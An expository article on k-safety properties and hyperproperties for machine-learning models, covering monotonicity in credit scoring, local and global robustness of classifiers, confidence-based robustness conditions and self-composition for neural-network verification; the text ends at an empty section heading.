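# Robustness, monotonicity and consistency of learned models as k-safety properties

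## Requirements that compare several runs of a model

A trained machine-learning model works, for most purposes, as a function that maps an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a question, to an output. Some requirements on a model concern one input at a time, while others concern how its outputs for different inputs relate to each other. Robustness means that a small change to the input leaves the output the same or nearly the same. Monotonicity means that raising some quantity, such as income, never pushes the output the wrong way. For language models, consistency includes giving the same answer when a question is reworded. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that states requirements on programs mathematically and tries to prove that programs meet them, call all of these k-safety properties, which are requirements for which any violation can be shown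 with at most k runs of the system.

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, illustrate such requirements with a bank's credit-screening model. The bank wants the model to deny a loan to anyone with no income. A single execution that outputs "grant" for an applicant with no income shows that the model violates this requirement. The bank also wants an applicant who gets a loan to still get it if their income rises. Suppose the model outputs "grant" for an applicant who earns 40,000 a year and "deny" for an otherwise identical applicant who earns 45,000. A lender may have sound reasons to accept this applicant or to reject them because of their debts, so either decision could be right by itself, and it takes both executions to show that the model violates the second requirement.

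Finding that fault did not require knowing the right decision. This is much of the appeal of such requirements for learned models, because a relation between two outputs is far easier to state than the right output, which often nobody can write down. For example, a formula for the correct label of every possible photograph would already solve the task the model is meant to learn.

### Runs, safety and hyperproperties

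The standard definitions come from *Hyperproperties* by Clarkson and Schneider (2009), who were writing about computer security. They model one execution of a system as a trace, which is a sequence of states, and the system as the set of all traces it can produce. For a learned model, two states usually suffice, the input and the output, so a run (another word for a trace) is the pair of x and f(x). In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) instead record the values that enter and leave every layer of a neural network. In a deterministic network the input determines all later values, so "for all runs" and "for all inputs" mean the same thing with either kind of trace.

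A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce belongs to the set. A safety property is a trace property in which each unacceptable trace has a finite beginning that no continuation could make acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file, where nothing later can undo the write. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to generated text, where a response that has turned harmful counts as harmful whatever words come next. A single run can show that a system violates a safety property.

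A trace property is a set of acceptable traces. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each representing an acceptable system, and a system satisfies the hyperproperty if its own set of traces is a member. Hyperproperties can therefore express requirements that compare executions. For example, a system may be required to keep its mean response time over all executions below one second. No trace property can express this requirement, because whether a slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

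Most hyperproperties are too loose for a short refutation. Clarkson and Schneider single out the ones that allow it. A hyperproperty S is k-safety if, for every system T that fails S, there is a finite set M of finite traces such that

- each trace in M is the beginning of some trace of T,
- M has at most k members, and
- every system T′ that also contains the traces in M, in this sense, fails S as well.

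For a model, this means that whoever finds the requirement broken can lay at most k of its runs on the table, and that any other model with those same runs would break the requirement too. Nothing about the rest of the model's behaviour can excuse them. With k = 1 the definition gives back ordinary safety. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate larger values with a secret that a system stores in k shares, all of which an attacker needs to reconstruct it. The system must never, across all its runs, output every share. If each run outputs one share and there are five shares, any four runs are harmless and the fifth completes the violation. (They also construct a requirement that is k-safety for no fixed k, a case that some demands of logical consistency resemble.)

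### Why the smallest k is the informative number

A set with at most k members also has at most k + 1, so every k-safety property is also a (k+1)-safety property. For example, the rule about applicants with no income is 1-safety, so it is also 2-safety and 50-safety. The value of k is therefore informative only when it is the smallest that works.

The smallest k for the rule about rising income is 2. A run that outputs "grant" could come from a model that grants every application, and a run that outputs "deny" could come from a model that denies every application. Both models satisfy the rule, so a single run cannot prove a violation, whereas two runs can.

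At the other extreme, k can be too large to be much use. Suppose a deterministic model must grant at least 30 per cent of 10,000 possible applications. Showing a violation takes 7,001 denials, since after 7,000 the model could still grant all the rest. The smallest k is therefore 7,001, and it grows with the number of applications. If the supply of applications is unlimited, a requirement on the average has no k at all, because later approvals can always offset the denials seen so far. On any finite set of N inputs, running a deterministic model once on each input reveals its complete behaviour, so every requirement is trivially N-safety. The k-safety label is informative when k is small and stays fixed as the set of inputs grows.

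A small k limits how many runs are needed to demonstrate a violation. For example, a rejected applicant can submit two applications to a regulator as evidence, and the regulator can check the complaint by running the model twice. Finding such a pair can take much more work, because 10,000 applications make almost 50 million pairs. Proving that no violation exists among them requires ruling out every pair.

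### The general form

The relations between runs that matter for learned models nearly all fit one formula. For a model f,

for all x₁, …, xₖ: if R(x₁, …, xₖ), then O(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)).

The input relation R selects which inputs to compare, and the output relation O is the condition that their outputs must meet. A violation is a list of inputs for which R holds and O fails. In the rule about rising income, R(x₁, x₂) holds when x₂ has a higher income than x₁ and agrees with it in every other field. O holds unless the first output is "grant" and the second is "deny".

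| Requirement | k | Input relation R | Output relation O |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no loan | 1 | income is zero | output is "deny" |
| A higher income never costs an applicant the loan | 2 | same application, higher income in x₂ | if the first output is "grant", so is the second |
| Small changes leave the class alone | 2 | x₁ and x₂ closer than ε | same class |
| Moving a car within the picture does not hide it | 2 | same scene, car in another place | same answer to "is there a car?" |
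| A reworded question gets the same answer | 2 | same question in other words | same answer |

A requirement that any k runs of a model satisfy some condition is a k-safety property, because a violation consists of k runs, and any other model with those runs violates it too. Such a requirement still holds when the inputs are restricted. For example, if a bank has shown that a higher income never hurts an application under its model, and then decides to consider only applicants under sixty, it does not need to prove this again. An average can change under such a restriction. A model that grants 30 per cent of all applications may grant a far smaller share of those from people under sixty.

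Two variants of the formula keep its basic structure. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) let the output relation refer to the inputs as well. Lipschitz continuity requires this because it limits the difference between two outputs to a fixed constant times the distance between their inputs. Athavale and colleagues compare two nearby inputs only if the network classifies one of them with high confidence, that is, with a class probability above some threshold κ. This places a condition on an output in the "if" part, but the condition can be moved to the "then" part. "If the inputs are close and the confidence exceeds κ, the classes agree" is equivalent to "if the inputs are close, then the confidence is at most κ or the classes agree", which has the general form again.

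### Classifiers and language models as functions

To apply the formula to a classifier, one must first decide what f is. A typical neural classifier computes a probability for each class in its last layer and then picks the class with the highest probability, so f(x) can be the whole list of probabilities or only the chosen class. Suppose an applicant's income rises and the probability of "grant" falls from 0.72 to 0.61. The class is "grant" both times, so this pair satisfies the rule about rising income if f(x) is the class, but it violates a rule that the probability of "grant" must not fall.

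A language model with fixed parameters is also a function. It takes a prompt and computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), then for the one after that. If the software always picks the most probable token, each prompt leads to one text, and f maps prompts to texts. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) defines two responses as consistent if their prompts are equivalent and the responses are equivalent too. This is a 2-safety property with R and O both written "≡". The hard part is deciding which prompts count as equivalent and which responses do.

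Most deployed systems draw tokens at random, however, so the prompt alone does not determine the text. One remedy is to count the random seed as part of the input. The other is to let f(x) be the probability distribution over texts, so that one run consists of a prompt and a whole distribution. Clarkson and Schneider allow for this in their treatment of probabilistic systems, where a state can record the probabilities of the steps that lead out of it. The choice affects what counts as a violation. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3 to each of two wordings of a question. The two distributions are identical, but if someone asks each wording once, the answers will differ 42 per cent of the time. A "yes" and a "no" refute the requirement that the texts agree, but they are only weak statistical evidence against the requirement that the distributions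 agree. Refuting the second requirement conclusively requires knowing the probabilities themselves.

The value of k also depends on what is counted as one run, so a figure for k means little without that definition. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a learned policy that steers a craft in a simulated moon landing. If the ground is lower, which leaves more time to land, the policy should succeed at least as often. Because the simulation is partly random, they play ten games from each of two starting positions, with matching random seeds, and compare the number of successes. They call this a 20-safety property, counting each game as one run. But each game calls the policy many times, so counting each call as a run would give a much larger k, while counting each batch of ten games as a run would give a k of 2.

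### How the idea reached learned models

The vocabulary is decades older than its use on neural networks. As Clarkson and Schneider recount, Leslie Lamport gave the first informal definition of safety properties in 1977. Security researchers then encountered requirements that no single execution could violate. One was noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated in 1982. It requires that the commands of users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance see, so checking it means comparing an execution with another that lacks those commands. In 2005 Tachio Terauchi and Alexander Aiken informally described 2-safety properties as those that two finite traces can refute. Clarkson and Schneider generalised this from two to k, and proved that a k-safety property of one system amounts to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side, a construction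 known as self-composition.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues applied the classification to learned models in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They surveyed the requirements researchers were placing on neural networks and sorted them by meaning and by the kind of trace evidence involved. They classified robustness around one fixed input as a trace property. They classified robustness over all inputs, monotonicity, and invariance under changes such as moving an object in an image as hyperproperties, all of them 2-safety. They treated fairness separately because many of its definitions compare probabilities across a whole population.

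Christakis and colleagues then generalised from particular relations to any relation a user wants to specify, and built a specification language and testing tool for this purpose. In their first version, in 2022, they claimed that nobody had yet explored how to specify k-safety properties for learned models. The conference version, *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2023), credits earlier work with the observation that hyperproperties can specify such models, which seems fairer. It cites Seshia and colleagues, and also Arnab Sharma and Heike Wehrheim, who tested models for monotonicity in 2020. Standard tools have been slow to support hyperproperties. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), VNN-LIB, the format in which researchers usually state properties for neural-network verifiers, could not express them.

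### Who writes the relations, and what they capture

The definition of k-safety does not specify R and O, so for every relation of this kind we have to ask who supplies them, and then whether a model that satisfies the resulting formula does what people wanted.

Christakis and colleagues leave users to write down what they expect in their own setting. This works well for a loan form, where income is a field and "higher" has an obvious meaning, but less well for perception. In his talk *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) asked, "How do you specify 'a car'?" Pixel distance is easy to write into R, but it can be large between two photographs of the same car taken from slightly different angles. Seshia advised starting from a requirement on the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles, which does not refer to the network's inputs or outputs.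 This gives engineers something precise to verify, but does not by itself produce an R and an O for the network.

A model can satisfy the formula without behaving as people wanted. A credit model that denies every application satisfies both of the bank's rules, as does one that uses income only to check that the applicant has some. This happens in practice. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* reports that its credit and recidivism models never violated certain properties, but four of these held because the features in question almost never affected the output. Accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model follows the rules either. If the bank's past records contain a loan granted at an income of 40,000 and one denied at 45,000 on otherwise identical applications, a model that reproduces the records perfectly breaks the rule about rising income.

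The formal requirement can also miss cases it was meant to cover. Seshia and colleagues require monotonicity in income "all else being equal", so R holds only between applications that match in every other field. Suppose an applicant earns more because she has changed employers, and her entry for years in the current job drops from eight to zero. Her old and new applications differ in two fields, so R does not hold between them. The model can then reject her new application without violating the requirement, even though she understood the bank to promise that a better-paid job would not make her lose the loan.

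## Robustness around one input and robustness everywhere

A photograph has no field like income that one could raise while leaving everything else alone, so for images and other numerical inputs, researchers usually write the input relation as a limit on distance. Inputs close together should get the same class, but neural networks often fail this requirement. An attacker can make the network assign a photograph to a completely different class by changing it so slightly that no person would notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

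Robustness also appeals to people who verify software, because they often struggle to find a specification to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that engineers can require robustness of every network without writing a new specification for each system. Engineers still have to choose a distance. A common choice for images is the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, two images at an L∞ distance of 0.01 may differ in every pixel, but by no more than 0.01 in each.

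### Robustness around one input

A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀ if every input within distance ε of x₀ gets the required class. Definitions differ on where the required class comes from, and this changes the smallest k for which local robustness is a k-safety property.

*SpecRepair* (2021) defines robustness for a desired class c:

for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = c.

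Here ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and class(f(x)) is the class with the highest score. Suppose x₀ is a photograph of a panda and c is its known label, "panda". If a network outputs "gibbon" for some image within ε of x₀, that single run violates the requirement, so the requirement is a 1-safety property.

Katz and colleagues compare the nearby input with the network's own answer at x₀:

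for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)).

When this requirement applies to all networks, its smallest k is 2, for the same reason as the rule about rising income. A network that outputs "gibbon" for every image satisfies the requirement, so a run that outputs "gibbon" shows a violation only together with a run on x₀ that has a different output.

Researchers, including Athavale and colleagues, nevertheless usually call local robustness a safety property. They are analysing a particular network, so they can run it on x₀ beforehand. If the class is "panda", they can write "panda" into the formula in place of class(f(x₀)), and one further run is then enough to refute the formula. Boetius and Leue explain that x₀ is a fixed reference point, so anyone who knows its class can judge any nearby input by running the network once.

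When the network misclassifies x₀, it also matters whether the required class is the known label or the network's own answer. A network that outputs "gibbon" for the panda photograph and for everything near it meets the requirement if the class is its own answer, but not if it is the known label. Katz and colleagues describe their aim as showing that small changes to a *correctly classified* input cannot cause a misclassification, although their formula does not mention correctness. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, includes correctness by describing robustness in terms of the difference between the correct label and the prediction. This requires someone to know the label and to assume that it stays correct for every input within ε.

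In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove a lower bound on the distance between locally robust inputs of different classes. Suppose a classifier gives the same class to everything within ε of x₁, and likewise around x₂, but gives x₁ and x₂ different classes. Then x₁ and x₂ are more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both, and the classifier would have to give it both classes.

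Local robustness has two drawbacks, according to Katz and colleagues. First, the right ε varies from input to input. An input deep inside the region of one class should tolerate large changes, while for an input near the boundary between two classes even a tiny ε may be acceptable. Second, a result for one input need not hold for unchecked inputs. Checking more inputs helps little, because there are too many possible inputs to cover. An image in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, and a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 in the L∞ distance spans at most a fifth of each pixel's range, so covering every possible image would take at least 5⁷⁸⁴ neighbourhoods, a number with 548 digits.

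### Why the obvious global version forces a constant

The obvious remedy is to drop the fixed x₀ and make the same demand of every pair of nearby inputs in the domain D:

for all x, y in D: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(y)).

This property, naive global robustness, is a 2-safety property, but it is nearly useless because only a constant classifier satisfies it on a connected domain. One such domain is the set D of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Any image in D can be changed into any other through a series of steps small enough that robustness requires the label to stay the same at each step, so all images in D must have the same label.

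1. Choose any two images a and b. Every point on the straight line between them is also an image in D.
2. Choose a whole number N that is at least ‖a − b‖/ε, and divide the line into N equal steps, with p₀ = a, pᵢ = a + (i/N)(b − a) and p_N = b.
3. Each step has length ‖a − b‖/N, which is at most ε. The requirement therefore gives pᵢ and pᵢ₊₁ the same class.
4. Following the chain from p₀ to p_N, a and b have the same class. Since a and b could be any two images, the classifier gives every image the same class.

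With ε = 0.01 and the L∞ distance, a hundred steps of size at most ε are enough to turn any photograph of a cat into any photograph of a dog. If the network classifies both photographs correctly, its predicted class must change at one of these steps, and the images before and after that step violate robustness everywhere.

In a connected domain, every input can be reached from a in steps of at most ε, each landing in the domain, even if the domain bends and does not contain the straight line between them. Any input within ε of a reachable input is also reachable, so a gap would separate any unreachable inputs from the reachable ones, and a connected domain has no such gap.

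The proof uses no facts about neural networks, so better training cannot help. Even a flawless classifier of cats and dogs would not be globally robust if it answered for every possible image. *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) calls global robustness "almost impossible" because most networks have adversarial examples, which understates the problem and wrongly attributes it to flaws in the networks.

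A naively robust model must give two inputs the same answer if steps of length ε can link them. Digital images usually have 256 levels of brightness per pixel, so they form a set of isolated points. If ε is smaller than one level, no two different images are close enough to compare, and every classifier is vacuously robust. If ε is one level or more, steps can again link the images. A loan form mixes both cases. Suppose the form records income as a number and housing as "owner" or "tenant", and the distance treats owners and tenants as far apart. No series of steps leads from an owner to a tenant, so a model may treat them differently. But steps do lead from a tenant with no income to a tenant with a high one, so a naively robust model must give all tenants the same answer whatever they earn. Athavale and colleagues noted in 2024 that two earlier methods for verifying fairness had divided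 up the inputs by category in this way, and that this does not allow the class to change when only continuous inputs change.

One could also restrict D to realistic inputs. If all real photographs of cats lay more than ε from all real photographs of dogs, a useful classifier could satisfy the naive requirement on real photographs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describing the meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs, which generate inputs at random. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, doubt that this is possible in general, since a formal description of the meaningful inputs usually does not exist. Even with such a description, there might be no gap between the classes. Some people nearly close the top of a 4, for example, so some handwritten digits could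 be either a 4 or a 9.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also consider changes other than small distances, such as brightening an image, shifting it or blacking out a small square. They state that no non-trivial classifier satisfies the naive requirement for any non-trivial change, because some inputs always lie close to a boundary between classes. This is correct for small distances, and the walk shows that it also holds for brightening. Repeated brightening eventually turns any image white, since no pixel can exceed 1. Every image therefore has a chain of small brightenings to the same white image, and only a constant classifier passes. The claim is too strong for blacking out a fixed square at the centre, because a network that ignores the pixels in that square gives the same class before and after, and it can still use the rest of the image to tell a 2 from a 3.

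### Bounding how far the output moves

Researchers have not agreed on one repair. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several competing definitions of global robustness and concludes that a precise one still needs work. The oldest of those discussed here limits how much the scores may change and leaves the class out of it. Katz and colleagues introduced it in *Reluplex* (2017), a paper about a verification tool of the same name. With ε for the input distance and δ for the permitted change in the output (they use the letters the other way round), it reads:

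for all x, y in D: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then |f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(y)| < δ for every class ℓ.

Here f_ℓ(x) is the score of class ℓ, which may be a probability or a logit, the raw score that the softmax layer turns into a probability. The walk no longer forces f to be constant, because the scores may change slightly at every step, but it still limits how small δ can be. If the probability of "cat" falls from 1 to 0 over a hundred steps, at least one step changes it by 0.01 or more, so the requirement fails for any δ up to 0.01.

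Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that this definition does not capture what people want from a classifier, which is for the class to stay the same. With two classes and δ = 0.05, the definition allows the probability of "cat" to fall from 0.51 to 0.49, which changes the class, but forbids a fall from 0.99 to 0.90, which does not.

The bound guarantees that the predicted class stays the same when its probability is high enough. Suppose f outputs probabilities and gives "cat" more than ½ + δ at x. Any input within ε of x then gives "cat" more than ½, so "cat" is still the predicted class. With δ = 0.05, any class with a probability above 0.55 at x remains the prediction for all inputs within ε of x.

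*gRoMA* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with the probability that the score of a given class changes by less than δ between two randomly chosen nearby inputs. This probability describes typical behaviour, but a requirement on it, like a requirement on an average, has no fixed k, because one bad pair does not refute the claim that 99 per cent of pairs are good.

A Lipschitz bound limits the change in proportion to the distance:

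for all x, y in D: |f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(y)| ≤ K_ℓ · ‖x − y‖ for every class ℓ.

For inputs within ε of each other, a Lipschitz bound limits the change to K_ℓ · ε, so it implies a bound of the kind Katz and colleagues use for any δ greater than K_ℓ · ε. The converse fails because their bound allows a jump of slightly less than δ between two almost identical inputs, while a Lipschitz bound allows no jumps.

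Each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some fixed factor, and the product of these factors bounds the stretch of the whole network. Such a network therefore has a Lipschitz constant K_ℓ whatever it has learned, and this property is useful only if K_ℓ is small enough. For logits, K_ℓ must be small compared with the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. A network with a large constant can still give robust answers if this gap is large.

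### Adding a class for "not robust here"

Leino and colleagues keep the demand that classes agree, but let the model decline to answer. They add an extra class, written ⊥, which signals that the model could not certify its answer as robust. Their definition is

for all x, y: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = ⊥, or F(y) = ⊥, or F(x) = F(y),

where F(x) is the class, possibly ⊥, that the model outputs. A walk from a cat to a dog now has to pass through inputs labelled ⊥, and the band of such inputs must be so wide that no step of length ε can cross it.

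They also show how to build a model that satisfies the definition by construction, using Lipschitz bounds on the logits. Let j be the winning class at x. Within a distance r of x, the logit of j can fall by at most K_j · r, and the logit of another class i can rise by at most K_i · r. So i cannot overtake j if

f_j(x) > f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) · r.

The model computes the largest value of the right-hand side over all other classes i and uses it as the score of ⊥. If ⊥ has the highest score, the model declines to answer. If j still has the highest score, no other class can overtake it within distance r of x, so the original classifier is locally robust at x with radius r. Setting r = ε/2 is enough to satisfy the global definition. If the model gives two inputs different classes, the original classifier is locally robust at both with radius ε/2, so by the halfway-point argument the inputs are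 more than ε apart.

People who use the model then have to accept that it may decline to answer. Leino and colleagues point out that this works the same way as running a certification routine beside an ordinary classifier and passing on only certified answers, so the extra class is no drawback for an engineer who wanted such certificates anyway. Boetius and Leue see another advantage in the definition, which allows a model to be non-robust on images of pure noise, where no answer would mean much.

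As Leino and colleagues acknowledge, a model that outputs ⊥ for every input also satisfies the definition. They discourage this through training: no training example has ⊥ as its correct label, so training penalises every ⊥ output. They then report the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate, which would be zero for a model that always output ⊥. On MNIST this share was 63 per cent for an L2 (straight-line) radius of 1.58.

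### Requiring agreement only for confident answers

Another group of repairs uses the confidence that the classifier already computes, meaning the largest probability in its softmax layer. One of them is the 2024 condition of Athavale and colleagues, with its confidence threshold κ:

for all x, y in D: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(y)).

The condition is one-sided because it doesn't constrain the confidence at y. The reasoning was that the class must be able to change near a boundary, since otherwise only constant classifiers would satisfy the condition, but that an attacker should not be able to change a confident answer by making a small change to the input.

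This works because softmax probabilities change continuously along the walk. Where the class switches from "cat" to "dog", the two classes have equal probability, so each has at most ½. If κ is ½ or above, the confidence at the boundary is therefore too low for the condition to apply. Geometrically, the requirement then means that every input with a confident answer must lie far enough inside its class that no change of size ε takes it out.

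Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the same one-sided form but measure confidence by the margin between the largest logit and the second largest. With two classes this makes no difference, because each margin corresponds to exactly one probability. For example, a margin of ln 3, about 1.1, corresponds to a probability of 0.75. With ten classes, the same margin can correspond to a probability anywhere from 0.25, if the nine other classes tie, to almost 0.75, if eight of them have probabilities near zero. An answer can therefore count as confident under one definition but not the other.

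They also search for the threshold itself, the smallest margin above which the network never changes its class under a given change to the image, instead of choosing a margin and checking whether the property holds. A variant rules out only particular mistakes. An engineer may tolerate a changed picture of a dog being classified as "cat", but not as "truck", so the output relation becomes "the second class is not 'truck'".

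Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider the one-sided condition too strict. They propose a two-sided condition, which they call symmetric:

for all x, y in D: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, conf(f(x)) > κ and conf(f(y)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(y)).

A network that satisfies the one-sided condition also satisfies the two-sided one with the same κ and ε, because the two-sided condition compares fewer pairs. The converse fails, and the paper gives as a counterexample a tiny classifier whose input is a single number x and whose logits for classes A and B are x and 0. It outputs A when x is at least 0 and B otherwise. The probability of A is eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which exceeds 0.75 when eˣ > 3, that is, when x > ln 3. By symmetry, the probability of B exceeds 0.75 when x < −ln 3.

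When κ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the two-sided condition holds because inputs confidently classified as A are more than 2 ln 3 (about 2.2) away from those confidently classified as B. The one-sided condition fails for x = 1.1 and y = −0.4, which are 1.5 apart. The classifier outputs A for x with a probability just above 0.75, but B for y with a probability of about 0.60.

The halfway-point argument explains why the two verdicts differ. Under the one-sided condition, the classifier is locally robust with radius ε at every input with a confident answer, so inputs with confident answers for different classes must be more than 2ε apart. The two-sided condition requires only that they be more than ε apart. In the example they are about 2.2 apart, which is more than ε = 1.5 but less than 2ε = 3.

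Whether it is reasonable to drop the one-sided demand depends on what the system's operators do with low-confidence answers. Athavale and colleagues describe a network that classifies an image as a dog with 95 per cent confidence and, after someone alters a few pixels, as a cat with 60 per cent. If the operators reject every answer below 80 per cent, perhaps sending those images to a person for inspection, nobody acts on the wrong answer. If the network classified the altered image as a cat with more than 80 per cent confidence, that would be a real failure, and it would violate the two-sided condition.

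The argument is convincing for a system that rejects low-confidence answers. If we write ⊥ for every answer with a confidence of κ or less, the two-sided condition becomes exactly the definition that Leino and colleagues proposed. Their construction derives ⊥ from Lipschitz bounds, which guarantees the property, whereas with a confidence threshold the property still has to be proved. For a system that acts on every answer, the two-sided condition is too weak, because the system can accept the altered dog as a cat. Even if a system rejects low-confidence answers, an attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer may still be able to cause a rejection, which matters if the system has to decide within a second.

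### What happens when the logits are rescaled

Both confidence conditions depend on the classifier's confidence, which can change while all its decisions stay the same. Suppose a classifier has logits (x, 0) on the domain from −5 to 5, and we divide both logits by 5. This doesn't change which logit is larger, so no input changes class. But the highest confidence, at the two ends of the domain, falls from about 0.99 to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, which is below the threshold of 0.75. Both conditions then hold for every ε, even an ε of 10 that covers the entire domain, because no input is classified confidently enough for them to apply.

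If we instead multiply the logits by 5, the classifier outputs A at 0.3 and B at −0.3, both with a confidence of about 0.82, so even the two-sided condition fails.

| Logits | Confidence exceeds 0.75 when | One-sided, ε = 1.5 | Two-sided, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5x, 0) | x is more than 0.22 from zero | fails | fails |
| (x, 0) | x is more than 1.10 from zero | fails | holds |
| (x/5, 0) | never, on this domain | holds vacuously | holds vacuously |

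All three classifiers make the same decision for every x, and an attacker must change the input by the same amount to flip a decision in each. They are therefore equally robust for someone who uses only the class. The verdicts differ because they depend on how each classifier reports its confidence. A failed robustness check can become a passed one through a routine adjustment, in which engineers divide a trained network's logits by a constant, called the temperature, so that its stated confidence better matches how often it is right.

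Athavale and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that a guarantee of confidence-based robustness can be vacuous if no input in the domain reaches the chosen confidence. Their verification tool tests some inputs as it runs, but it does not search systematically for one with a confident answer. It found such inputs for every network they studied except one, from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They kept the results for that network because it is a standard benchmark, but any guarantee for it may be vacuous.

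One such input rules out a completely vacuous result, but this is a weak safeguard for the two-sided condition. If the original classifier, with logits (x, 0), is restricted to the domain from −1 to 5, it gives confident answers for A, but its confidence in B never rises above about 0.73. The two-sided condition then holds for every ε, because there is no confident B to conflict with a confident A. A better check would look for confident answers in at least two classes, and then count how many realistic inputs get a confident answer. Neither check is a k-safety property, because although a single run can prove that a confident answer for B exists, no finite number of runs on a continuous domain can prove that there isn't one.

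Confidence measured by the margin between logits still depends on scale, but the dependence is easier to see. For ε = 1.5, the margin above which the original classifier never changes class is 1.5, and the largest margin on the domain from −5 to 5 is 5. Dividing the logits by 5 reduces these margins to 0.3 and 1. Again, no input in the domain would reach a fixed threshold of 1.5, but the smallest margin that works, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute, is 30 per cent of the largest in both cases.

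The construction with Lipschitz bounds passes the test. In the original classifier, the logit of A has Lipschitz constant 1 and the logit of B has Lipschitz constant 0. With a radius of 0.75, the model outputs A when x > 0.75, B when x < −0.75, and ⊥ in between. Dividing the logits by 5 also divides the constants by 5. The lead of A over B shrinks to x/5 and the required lead shrinks to 0.15, so the model still outputs A exactly when x > 0.75.

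## Proving that two runs stay related

Tests can refute a requirement on pairs of inputs, but no finite number of tests can prove it on a continuous domain. Neural-network verifiers are programs that produce proofs about single runs. Given a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, a verifier tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region, or to find an input for which it does not. Self-composition, which runs k copies of the network side by side, lets engineers use the same verifiers for pairs of runs.

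### Two copies in one network

Take the credit model f and the rule that a higher income must not lower the score for "grant".

1. Make a second copy of f with the same weights. The two copies form one larger network, which takes two applications (x, x′) and outputs both scores (f(x), f(x′)).
2. Impose the input relation R: x′ has a higher income than x and the same entries everywhere else.
3. Negate the output relation O: f(x′) is lower than f(x).
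4. Ask a verifier whether any input of the larger network meets both conditions. If the verifier proves that none does, the rule holds for every pair. If it finds one, that input consists of two applications that together violate the rule.

In 2024 Athavale and colleagues did this with Marabou, a verifier that represents the input and output of every neuron as variables in a system of constraints. The hidden neurons are ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They built the second copy by duplicating every variable and constraint. Marabou's constraint language cannot express that two classes differ, so they ran separate queries for each class that x might get.

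Copying the network makes the problem much harder. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, and once the state of every unit is known, the network is linear and easy to analyse. A network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, about 10¹⁵, while two copies have up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Verifiers can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but in the worst case, the number they must check is still squared. The verifier must also cover a larger region of inputs. In a small neighbourhood of one photograph, most units stay on or stay off, but far more of them switch over a whole domain. Boetius and Leue recall that in 2017 Katz and colleagues found global robustness infeasible to verify with the tools of the time.

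### Writing the relations as small networks

Some verifiers accept only a box as the input region, meaning a separate range for each input variable, and only a simple condition on the output. R doesn't fit in a box because it links two inputs. Boetius and Leue therefore attach two auxiliary networks, one before the copies to generate related inputs from a box, and one after them to compute a number that is negative exactly when O fails. These networks are built by hand from ordinary parts rather than trained, using identities such as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so they express the relations exactly.

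For robustness, the front network takes an input x and a change τ, each entry of which lies between −ε and ε. It outputs x and x + τ, with any value that leaves the domain moved back to the edge. This produces every pair within ε of each other in the L∞ distance, and no other pairs. To limit the change in the scores to δ, the back network computes

δ − max over ℓ of |f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(y)|.

Agreement between classes also fits. With two classes, let m and m′ be the lead of "grant" over "deny" in the two runs. The back network can compute

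max(min(m, m′), min(−m, −m′)).

Leads of 2 and 0.5 give 0.5, so the classes agree. Leads of 2 and −0.5 give −0.5, which is a violation.

Together, the auxiliary networks and the copies form one network that takes inputs from a box and outputs a single number, which must never be negative. This is a 1-safety property, which verifiers that accept networks with branches, such as α,β-CROWN, can check. The construction shows that existing tools can accept such problems as input, but Boetius and Leue ran no experiments to test whether the tools can solve them in reasonable time.

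Their encoding of monotonicity contains an error. Its front network takes two complete inputs and orders only the chosen feature, without making the other features equal. For the loan model, this would compare a rich applicant who has heavy debts with a poor one who has none. It would also compare any two applicants with the same income in both directions, so their scores would have to be identical. Only a model that ignores everything except income could pass. The encoding can be fixed by feeding in two incomes and a single set of other entries, which the front network gives to both copies.

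### Why separate bounds are too loose

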